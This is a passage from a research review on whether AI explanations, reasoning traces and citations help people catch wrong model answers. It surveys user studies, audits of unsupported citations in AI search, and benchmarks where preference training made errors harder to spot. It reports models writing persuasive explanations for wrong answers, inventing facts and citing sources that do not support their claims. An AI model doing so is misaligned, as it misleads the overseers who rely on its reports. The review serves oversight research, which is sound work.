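For the group that read traces, this is 100 + 76.0 − 2 × 60.4, or about 55%. The other groups' results are about 53% with nothing, 58% with a one-sided explanation, 52% with a summary and 47% with a two-sided explanation. The two tables differ by about one percentage point at most, so they show the same overall pattern.

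Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures only partly support this. People who read traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. They were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their accuracy was 60.4%, the same as that of the group with two-sided explanations. The description fits one-sided explanations better, because these raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. But they also raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 points, so by this measure even they were somewhat informative.

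The paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust". It defines this as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which differs from wrong acceptance. However, in its figures, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 41.9% for traces.

Much of this remains statistically uncertain. Palod and colleagues compared each of the other groups with the two-sided group, but never compared traces with the answer alone. Of their twelve comparisons of accuracy and acceptance, two were significant at the 5% level. People with two-sided explanations were more accurate than people with only the answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). They did not accept significantly fewer wrong answers than people who saw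 no explanation (p = 0.156), the comparison that matters most when deciding whether to show such explanations at all. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, since a simpler analysis in the same paper gives a range from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 17.

Two-sided explanations are still the most promising of the five options, because readers given them accepted wrong answers least often and were not led to reject right ones. It is less clear why they would work. In the paper's example, the model had correctly solved a calculus problem with a shortcut that is valid only for even functions, whose graphs are symmetrical about the vertical axis. The reasons in favour noted that the function was even. The reasons against included that the shortcut could fail "if one incorrectly assumes f(x) is odd", a mistake the model had not made. When an answer is wrong, the reasons against it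 might identify a real mistake, and readers might notice that it is real and not hypothetical. Or the reasons against may just remind readers to think again. The study can't distinguish these possibilities.

Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar. In some conditions, they highlighted both the most positive and the most negative words in a review, or gave arguments for the AI's top two answers to an LSAT question. In their pilot study, this reduced the harm explanations did when the AI was wrong, but in the main study it did not significantly change overall accuracy. They also tried showing the case for the second answer only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

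The comparison between traces and summaries matters for commercial systems because they usually show only a summary. In the calculus example, the trace raises the question of whether the shortcut is always valid, then derives it again. The summary states that the shortcut applies and gives the result "after performing the necessary calculations". Readers can test the steps in the trace but have little to test in the summary. In the paper's table, people who read summaries were also six percentage points worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read traces, although the paper doesn't test that gap. The gap was wider among those who thought they might solve a problem given time, whose accuracy was 61.7% with a trace, 51.8% with a summary and 47.4% with only the answer.

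Readers' ratings were a poor guide to the explanations' value. Readers rated one-sided explanations best for helping them understand how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer, although a different model had written those explanations afterwards without seeing how DeepSeek R1 worked. They gave the worst ratings to traces, the only text that DeepSeek R1 had produced on the way to its answer.

Readers caught wrong answers more often when they didn't find the trace helpful. Converting the paper's percentages back into counts, they accepted 43 of 51 wrong answers (84%) when they found the trace helpful, but 11 of 49 (22%) when they did not. Palod and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of good explanations, and people may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. But wrong answers were also somewhat more common among the traces that people found unhelpful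 (56%, against 45% of the others). So a trace that a reader can't follow may be a weak warning that the answer is wrong, and a polished explanation would remove that warning.

### When explanations helped readers correct the model

Explanations had a much clearer benefit in one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), but none in the others. The researchers recruited science and engineering students and paid them for each correct answer. Some problems were visual puzzles, in which the solver works out the pattern in a grid of abstract figures and chooses the missing figure from eight options. The others were LSAT questions with four options.

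In a first study, 27 students answered each visual puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the areas that had influenced a specialised image model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the students saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

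A larger study gave 100 other students different kinds of help with visual puzzles, with 20 students in each group. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students who worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, or how often students rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. It was lowest with written explanations, at 16.2%, and highest when students saw the probability the AI gave each option, at 37.5%. With so few students, this difference could be due to chance.

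The third study, with 80 students and LSAT questions, had a very different result. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and again six out of ten were right. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
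| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so persuasion alone can't explain the result. They were significantly more accurate than every other group, and the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Students who saw only the AI's answers would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of them. Showing probabilities did not help, partly because ChatGPT-5 was often very confident when it was wrong. The same problem limits the remedy that Steyvers and colleagues found, since wording that matches a model's confidence is only as reliable as that confidence.

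Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the LSAT because its questions are written too. This fits the theory that explanations help when they make checking take less effort. For example, a student can reread a few lines to check a claim that an option assumes something the passage never states. The puzzles also have everything on the page, but to check a written explanation, the student must match each phrase to shapes in up to 16 small pictures. That resembles following the written directions in the maze experiment, which did not help either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had trouble counting the shapes, so its puzzle explanations may have been worse as well as harder to check.

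ChatGPT-5's explanations can't have helped only because readers could check the reasons on the page, however. The expert explanations of the LSAT questions concerned the same passages and were just as easy to compare with them, yet they helped much less. They had not helped Bansal and colleagues' participants either. One likely reason for the difference is that ChatGPT-5's explanations covered all four options. Cohen and colleagues had asked it for a sentence or two on each option and how that option related to the argument, and they showed its explanations unedited. When its chosen answer was wrong, a student could therefore compare the reasons for that answer with what ChatGPT-5 had written about the right one. An expert explanation of a wrong answer was an argument that a researcher had written to make that answer sound right.

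If this is correct, the LSAT result has more in common with two-sided explanations than with an ordinary explanation of a single answer. Nobody has tested this idea directly. The LSAT and puzzle studies also used different models, so Cohen and colleagues say they cannot isolate any one cause. The benefit was also limited, since students with ChatGPT-5's explanations failed to correct more than half of its errors, although they had all the information they needed.

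## Experiments and audits of cited evidence

An explanation that cites a source gives readers something to check besides its own words. But a citation helps an overseer only if four things are true:

1. The source exists.
2. It contains what the explanation attributes to it.
3. What it contains supports the answer.
4. The reader looks.

In the cleaning-contract example, explanations C and D cite clause 12.3 in identical words, so both meet the criterion of specific evidence. But D misreports the clause, and even C would mislead if another clause suspended 12.3 for the first two years. If the contract ended at clause 11, both would cite a clause that doesn't exist. The citations help only a manager who opens the contract.

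### Explanations compared with source passages

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested whether people check claims better with a model's explanation or with the passages behind it. In the study, 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, each judged 20 claims. Half of the claims were false, and all came from a game in which writers try to fool their readers. The first group saw only the claim, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search system. The third saw the claim with a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those paragraphs, and the fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two ChatGPT arguments, one for the claim and one against it.

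| Shown with the claim | Correct judgements when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct judgements when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People judged claims correctly 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanations, 73% with passages, and 59% with the claim alone. Checking a claim took about one minute with an explanation and two and a half with passages. But ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by copying them. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Many of those who read it wrote that it was convincing because it quoted the passages, which they could not see. Some of those quotations, or the reasoning from them,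 were wrong.

Si and colleagues conclude that adding explanations to passages has no benefit, but groups of 16 are too small to establish that. In the table, adding the explanation raises accuracy by 8 percentage points when ChatGPT is right and lowers it by 11 when ChatGPT is wrong. On those figures, it would raise overall accuracy if ChatGPT were right more than about 58% of the time. At ChatGPT's actual rate of 78%, the gain would be about four points. These figures are not statistically secure, but they suggest that the choice depends on the overseer's aim. Someone who mainly wants to catch the model's errors may be better off with the passages alone.

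The passages also gave people a better way to catch errors. Among people who had only the explanation and correctly rejected it, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Stronger models rarely make such mistakes, judging by Brassard's figures. People who also had the passages mostly relied on those (64%), a method that still works when the explanation is coherent but requires the right passages. For 18.5% of the claims, the search had missed some of the necessary evidence, and both ChatGPT and the readers were less accurate on those claims.

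Seeing arguments for both sides helped people when ChatGPT's ordinary verdict was wrong but hurt them when it was right. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, two-sided explanations did not make people reject more right answers. Participants in that experiment also saw the model's answer, whereas participants in this one had to work out which argument to believe. This was hard when ChatGPT invented facts to support the wrong side. For example, it defended a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by writing that he ranked third in history for wins, when he ranked fifth.

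### How often people open links

In deployed systems, a citation is usually a link. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied links and explanations together in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the links came from the search engine Perplexity.

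| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Three links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and three links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the wrong answers to these questions seemed more plausible. Adding an explanation made them more willing to accept both. Adding links instead reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points and slightly raised acceptance of right ones. But when people saw both links and an explanation, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw only the answer.

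When links were available, people opened at least one in 25.8% of cases. Of the 308 participants, 189 never did so, while 45 did so every time. People who opened a link accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% for those who had links but left them closed. Some of that gap may exist because careful people open more links. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, but opening them was evidently not enough for people to catch most of the wrong answers. People spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a link and about one minute when they did not.

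People checked sources more often when researchers were watching. In a preliminary study, 16 people talked through their thinking on a video call while they used ChatGPT, and they checked the sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT gave any. One participant at first accepted an answer about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, then corrected it after learning from a source that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

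Visible contradictions also helped participants reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with such explanations, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not control which explanations had contradictions, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

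### Citations and trust

A citation can also make an answer seem more trustworthy to people who never look at the citation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either the top Google results for the text of the answer (the "valid" condition) or taken from other people's questions (the random condition).

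Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for differences between participants, valid citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that trust increased even when the citations were random, but they report no direct test of that 0.13-point increase. The valid citations were pages on the same topic that a program found after the chatbot had answered, and nobody checked whether they supported the answers.

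Participants checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation to reveal its web address, so they probably read the cited page for even fewer. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because doubt had led them to check. Those who revealed a random address did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding only links to Theta's answers led people to accept fewer of its wrong answers. The links also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong (5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.92 for the answer alone).

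### Evidence in the same window

Opening a link takes effort, and people look at evidence far more often when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowdworkers assess a model's verdicts on eight claims. Each verdict came with the model's certainty as a percentage and two short documents that opened in the same window. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

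The researchers also compared explanations of the model's verdict with explanations of its uncertainty. For example, the model judged with 31% certainty that it was false to claim a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had used to build it. The explanation of the verdict cited evidence that a well-placed windmill could generate that much energy in three years or less. The explanation of the uncertainty listed phrases in the documents that agreed or conflicted with the claim, and described how each had raised or lowered the model's certainty. A third group saw a vacuous explanation that only restated the verdict and the percentage.

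| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Participants who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| Restatement only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

People's use of the verdicts did not differ significantly between the groups, although they found both kinds of real explanation more helpful than the restatement. People shown uncertainty explanations accepted wrong verdicts least often, but the difference could be due to chance, and some found the explanations confusing. People who saw only the restatement apparently compensated by reading more. An empty explanation may do little harm when the evidence is short and one click away, and a fuller one may lead some people to skip part of that evidence.

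Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues note that people in earlier studies opened links only 10% to 28% of the time, and about 7% of the time in one study of health questions. Placing the documents in the window probably led participants to open them more often, but the size of the effect is unknown because the experiment had no group with ordinary links. Choosing "more research" also had no downside for participants, who received a flat payment and did not have to do the research. At work, the same choice would take up an overseer's time.

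The researchers originally asked people to judge whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the model's verdict and explanation, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit per claim to turn attention back to the AI. The trials involved only a few people, but their behaviour fits the theory that an explanation matters little when checking is already easy.

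Participants also judged the evidence by its form. One wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the documents had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources". The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so the numbers alone had made the documents seem respectable.

### How often sources support the claims

The people in these experiments mostly had good sources to check, but users of deployed systems often don't. In an early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people examine the output of popular AI search engines and found many unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. Two years later, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all were bad at citing news.

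Many citations now lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports answering 130 research questions. A program extracted each claim with its citation and tested whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the stated facts. The table gives the results for six of the models. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

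| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

When the models were allowed to search more, the pages they cited supported a smaller share of their claims. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 79% with a limit of two tool uses to 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader who opened a link and saw a page on the right subject would usually notice nothing wrong. A long report with many citations may therefore look the most thoroughly researched even when its citations are the least reliable.

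The method may exaggerate the failures. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the citation may have belonged to only some of them. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The researchers calibrated the judge against only 50 to 100 human-reviewed judgements.

The biomedical audit in *OpenBioRQ* (2026) also checked whether cited sources existed separately from whether they supported the claim. Almost all the citations from two of the three open-weight models led to real papers or trials, but the third, GLM-5.1, often invented clinical trial identifiers. Of the 4,649 real citations, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. The support rate is therefore 37% or 84%, depending on whether partial support counts. When a different model judged the citations, the share marked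 as the wrong paper fell to 10.6%.

An audit's result can also depend on whether it counts whole responses or individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an audit by Wu and colleagues of medical answers from seven models. Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, but for GPT-4o with web search, only about 30% of individual statements lacked support. A single unsupported statement is enough for a response to fail. If each statement had a 10% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 65% of ten-statement responses would fail.

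*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a test on 100 tasks from ten fields, including medicine and law, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The results and methods differ too much to give a single error rate for AI citations. An overseer would need a rate for the specific system and kind of question.

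### An audit of health answers

One of the largest recent audits covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They obtained 24,060 statements and could check 12,175 of them against a cited page. A model trained to compare statements with sources classified 47.1% of these as supported. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

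On a sample of 100 statements, the classifier found support for 54%, while human coders found support for 67%. After correcting for the classifier's strictness, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the checkable statements had support, with a margin of error from 45.3% to 68.6%. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims with no citation. Overviews without any citations, which gave readers no sources to check, were also more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

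The classifier's rate is also uncertain because the researchers could not open every cited page. They set aside 2,618 statements that might have had support on a page they could not read. The rate would fall from 47.1% to 38.8% if none of these statements were supported, and rise to 56.5% if all were.

Audits of less specialised questions have found fewer failures. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support from the sources. Agnoli and colleagues cite a similar figure, 11%, for non-medical questions, but note that those questions were much simpler and a different model judged the claims. In their own audit, support was slightly less common for complex questions (46%) than for simple ones (52%). This difference is too small to explain the gap between the audits by itself.

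### Supported claims and wrong answers

Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete (the correlation was 0.01). They took their questions from HealthBench, which includes criteria that doctors wrote for each answer, and had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews by these criteria. Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them, earning 40.4% of the available points compared with 39.2%.

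Omissions are one reason citations may reveal so little. Missing content accounted for 89% of the points that overviews lost for accuracy, and stated errors for 11%. A reader could check every cited sentence, find it sound, and still not know that the answer left out a warning.

Agnoli and colleagues also suggest, as Wallat and colleagues did, that the model may answer from memory and add its citations afterward. In that case, a bad citation would not mean that the answer is wrong. A bad citation in explanation D probably does mean that, because the cited clause decides whether the company may leave. A web page about head injuries doesn't decide how to treat a child, so a claim that the page fails to support may still be true. A reader therefore learns more from a failed citation when the answer depends on that source than when another source could support it equally well. The near-zero correlation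 is partly due to rough measurement, however, since errors by the classifier and the grader would both hide a real relationship. Among shorter questions, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.06.

A model that cites sources more often is not necessarily more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares six models on questions about the news. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Across the six models, the relationship between citation rate and accuracy was weak and not statistically significant, though six models are too few to rule out a relationship.

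### From crowdworkers to professional reviewers

The audits don't measure how readers use citations, and the experiments mostly gave readers good citations, so combining the two gives only a rough idea of what happens in practice. Suppose 43% of cited statements lack support, as in the corrected estimate for health overviews, and a reader opens the sources about 26% of the time, as Kim and colleagues' participants did. If the reader is no more likely to open bad citations than good ones, they will open the sources for about 11 of every 43 unsupported statements, and they may still miss the problem in some of those.

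Professional reviewers might do better because they know the subject, may have to answer for mistakes, and can spend more than a few minutes on a claim. But they also read longer documents under deadlines and may have dozens of citations to check. The four experiments used members of the public doing short tasks for small payments, so the results don't show which of these differences matters more. Warren and colleagues call for tests with experts in the relevant field, who may respond to explanations differently from crowdworkers.

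Professional work is not always checked. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes a publication by the accounting firm KPMG that turned out to be full of AI hallucinations. This one case doesn't show how often professionals miss false material, because the errors that reviewers catch before publication rarely make the news.

Warren and colleagues' participants were fairly alert to explanations that took evidence out of context, but they had only two short documents to compare. The researchers doubt that people would be as alert with longer or more complex material. An explanation could quote a long source accurately and still mislead a reader who opened it, if the passage that changes the quotation's meaning were many pages away.

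## Benchmarks and training experiments on spotting errors

Experiments with readers are slow and expensive, so most cover a few dozen questions and one or two models. To compare many models, Zhu and colleagues calculated an error verifiability score from other models' judgments. Researchers have also studied how training changes explanations and whether it can make errors easier to spot.

### The balanced score

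Raters, either people or models, judge whether each answer is right, both without the explanation and with it. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the explanation. For each group, they calculate the share of answers judged correctly with the explanation. The balanced score is the average of the four shares.

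In an invented example, a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The table compares two readers, one who accepts every answer that comes with an explanation and one who is more careful.

| Cell | Answers | Judged correctly by a reader who accepts everything | Judged correctly by a careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted without the explanation | 800 | 800 (100%) | 760 (95%) |
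| Right, rejected without it | 100 | 100 (100%) | 60 (60%) |
| Wrong, accepted without it | 70 | 0 (0%) | 14 (20%) |
| Wrong, rejected without it | 30 | 0 (0%) | 21 (70%) |
| Raw accuracy | | 90% | 85.5% |
| Balanced score | | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The careful reader has lower raw accuracy because they reject 80 right answers. But they catch 35 of the 100 wrong ones, while the other reader catches none.

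A reader who ignores the explanations and repeats every earlier judgment also gets a balanced score of 0.5, because they score 100% in two cells and 0% in the other two. So a score of 0.5 can come from a reader who is good at telling right answers from wrong ones but learns nothing from the explanations. Each cell counts equally, so in the example the 30 answers in the last cell affect the score as much as the 800 in the first. This makes the score unreliable when a model makes very few mistakes.

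### Students and model raters

Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 university students, who had passed a test of mathematics and English, to find out whether models judge explanations as people do. The students judged a model's answers to 40 competition-style problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw eight answers without explanations and eight others with them, and had three to four minutes for each, without a calculator or scratch paper.

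The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them. Each figure comes from about 150 judgments, so the difference is about four judgments and could easily be due to chance. Accepting every answer would have scored 50%, so these students could evidently check most answers themselves. That left little for the explanations to add, as the theory of verification predicts. The figures combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show whether explanations changed how often students accepted wrong ones.

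The model raters were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all small commercial models. When they had to judge immediately, they were right 55.0% of the time from the answer alone and 84.8% with the explanation. The gain was this large partly because Zhu and colleagues chose the problems so that quick model judgments would be wrong on half of them. When the raters could reason briefly first, they did just as well without an explanation (85.0%).

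Agreement between models and students was about 0.5 (Cohen's kappa) when the models saw only the answer and reasoned before judging, and when they read the explanation and judged immediately. Zhu and colleagues used these two settings for the rest of their work. They call the agreement high, though 0.5 is usually considered moderate. The two settings also differ not only in whether the model sees the explanation but in whether it can reason before judging.

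### More accurate models

Zhu and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, on four benchmarks at four stages of training. Accuracy rose sharply, with Tulu's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, going from 32% to 88%. The paper's tables also show a modest improvement in verifiability, although the paper describes it as stagnant. The balanced score rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between the first and last stages in all eight comparisons. Most of the gain came from right answers that raters had rejected without an explanation.

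The tables do support a narrower concern about preference optimisation, a training stage in which the model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. In all eight comparisons, this stage made raters better at recognising right answers and worse at recognising wrong ones. The largest loss was for Tulu on GSM8K. Among the wrong answers that raters had accepted without an explanation, the share they caught when given one fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers. The balanced score fell only on GSM8K, because elsewhere the gain on right answers was larger than the loss on wrong ones.

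The researchers then compared seven models on five benchmarks and found that the most accurate models tended to have the lowest balanced scores. The table shows the results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced score | Wrong answers accepted without the explanation, caught with it | Wrong answers rejected without the explanation, still rejected with it |
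|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 56.3% | 0.654 | 47.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.4% | 0.629 | 32.9% | 65.7% |
| Tulu 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 0.648 | 32.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 71.2% | 0.639 | 42.6% | 56.8% |
| Grok-4 | 71.6% | 0.539 | 7.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.1% | 0.590 | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.563 | 5.2% | 27.5% |

The last column is the most worrying. After reading DeepSeek-V3's explanations, raters accepted nearly three quarters of its wrong answers that they had previously rejected.

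But stronger models don't necessarily write more misleading explanations. They answer the easy questions correctly, so their remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where any rater would struggle. Sorting answers by the rater's judgment before it read the explanation only partly corrects for this, because a rater may reject a wrong answer to a hard question by luck and then accept it after reading almost any explanation. The raters were also weaker than several of the models they judged. Stronger raters might have caught more of the mistakes, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when Tu and colleagues showed it the reasoning behind an answer.

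Grading errors may also have distorted the results. On the factual benchmarks, a program marked a response wrong if it could not find a letter choice in it. If the program missed the letter in a correct response, raters who rightly accepted that response were counted as fooled. Such failures are plausible because Grok-4 was hardly more accurate on MMLU than the far smaller Qwen3.

On the mathematics benchmarks, the strongest models made too few errors for a reliable score. Each benchmark had 200 questions. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek-V3 got about three wrong and Qwen3 about four, so their low scores (0.567 and 0.516) depend heavily on those few answers. Llama 4 Maverick, which made about 19 errors, had the highest score of all seven models (0.833) despite being right on 90% of the problems.

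A smaller test by Zhu and colleagues avoids some of these problems by comparing responses from the same model. They generated several responses to each question and chose the one the model rated most likely to be correct. On MATH500, this raised Tulu's accuracy by 8.8 percentage points but its balanced score by only 0.006. For Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 4.0 points and its balanced score fell by 0.050. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily make the remaining errors easier to spot, although the evidence that it makes them harder to spot is much weaker.

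### Following another model's reasoning

Zhu and colleagues cite *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) as evidence that verifiability does not track accuracy. But that paper uses "verifiability" for how often a second model reaches the first model's answer after reading its reasoning trace. Agreement on a wrong answer counts as a success. The measure shows how clearly a trace leads to its conclusion, which is close to what this report calls support.

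Aggarwal and colleagues also measure "reusability", counting a trace as reusable if it turns the second model's wrong answer into a right one, or if a deliberately corrupted version of the trace turns the second model's right answer into a wrong one. They compare a high score to a great orator's power to persuade people who don't think for themselves.

Researchers ranked four models on five benchmarks by accuracy, and by the verifiability and reusability of their traces. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones, the accuracy ranking had an average agreement of 0.20 with the verifiability ranking and −0.53 with the reusability ranking. On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 was the least accurate model but had the most reusable traces. Rankings of only four models can differ greatly by chance, so this is weak evidence of a general pattern.

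A later version of the work, with larger models as readers, measures the helpful and harmful effects separately. On GSM8K, readers corrected 73.2% of their errors after seeing sound traces and abandoned 49.2% of their right answers after seeing corrupted ones. Larger readers were not always harder to mislead, as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was misled more easily than Phi-4 with 14 billion on all four benchmarks. The researchers had instructed models to corrupt the traces, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary errors would spread, but they show that a model can follow an argument closely without checking it.

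### Rewriting the explanations

Zhu and colleagues also tried to make existing explanations more useful without changing the answers. They had Tulu rewrite explanations by three small models in several ways. The table shows the change in balanced score, from the worst result among the three models to the best.

| Rewrite | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to −0.017 | −0.010 to +0.030 | +0.002 to +0.037 | −0.014 to +0.022 |
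| Formal style | −0.040 to −0.015 | −0.003 to +0.028 | +0.009 to +0.029 | −0.011 to +0.009 |
| Shorter text | −0.080 to −0.058 | −0.017 to +0.020 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.011 to +0.026 |
| Comparison with other responses | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Outside fact-checking | not tested | not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Changing the style of explanations had small and inconsistent effects on most benchmarks, but every change lowered the score on GSM8K. The shorter versions scored lowest there, although Tulu, the editor, had instructions to remove filler and restatements of the question while keeping every step. This directly tests the criterion against restating, and suggests that removing repetition does not by itself help a rater find errors. Tulu is a weak editor, so rewriting may also have damaged some explanations.

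Clearer formatting may help people even though it didn't help model raters. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which more readable formats helped people find errors. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a drawn path helped where written directions did not, probably because it was easier to follow. A model rater doesn't get tired or bored, so it gains little from easier text.

Hedging did not help much either. The researchers ranked explanations by the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain, trying every proportion from none to all. If confidence had identified the errors, hedging only some of the explanations should have worked best. In most cases, hedging all or none worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02. The models were often confident when they were wrong. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did help people in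 Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, so the value of hedging probably depends on how well a model's confidence predicts whether it is right.

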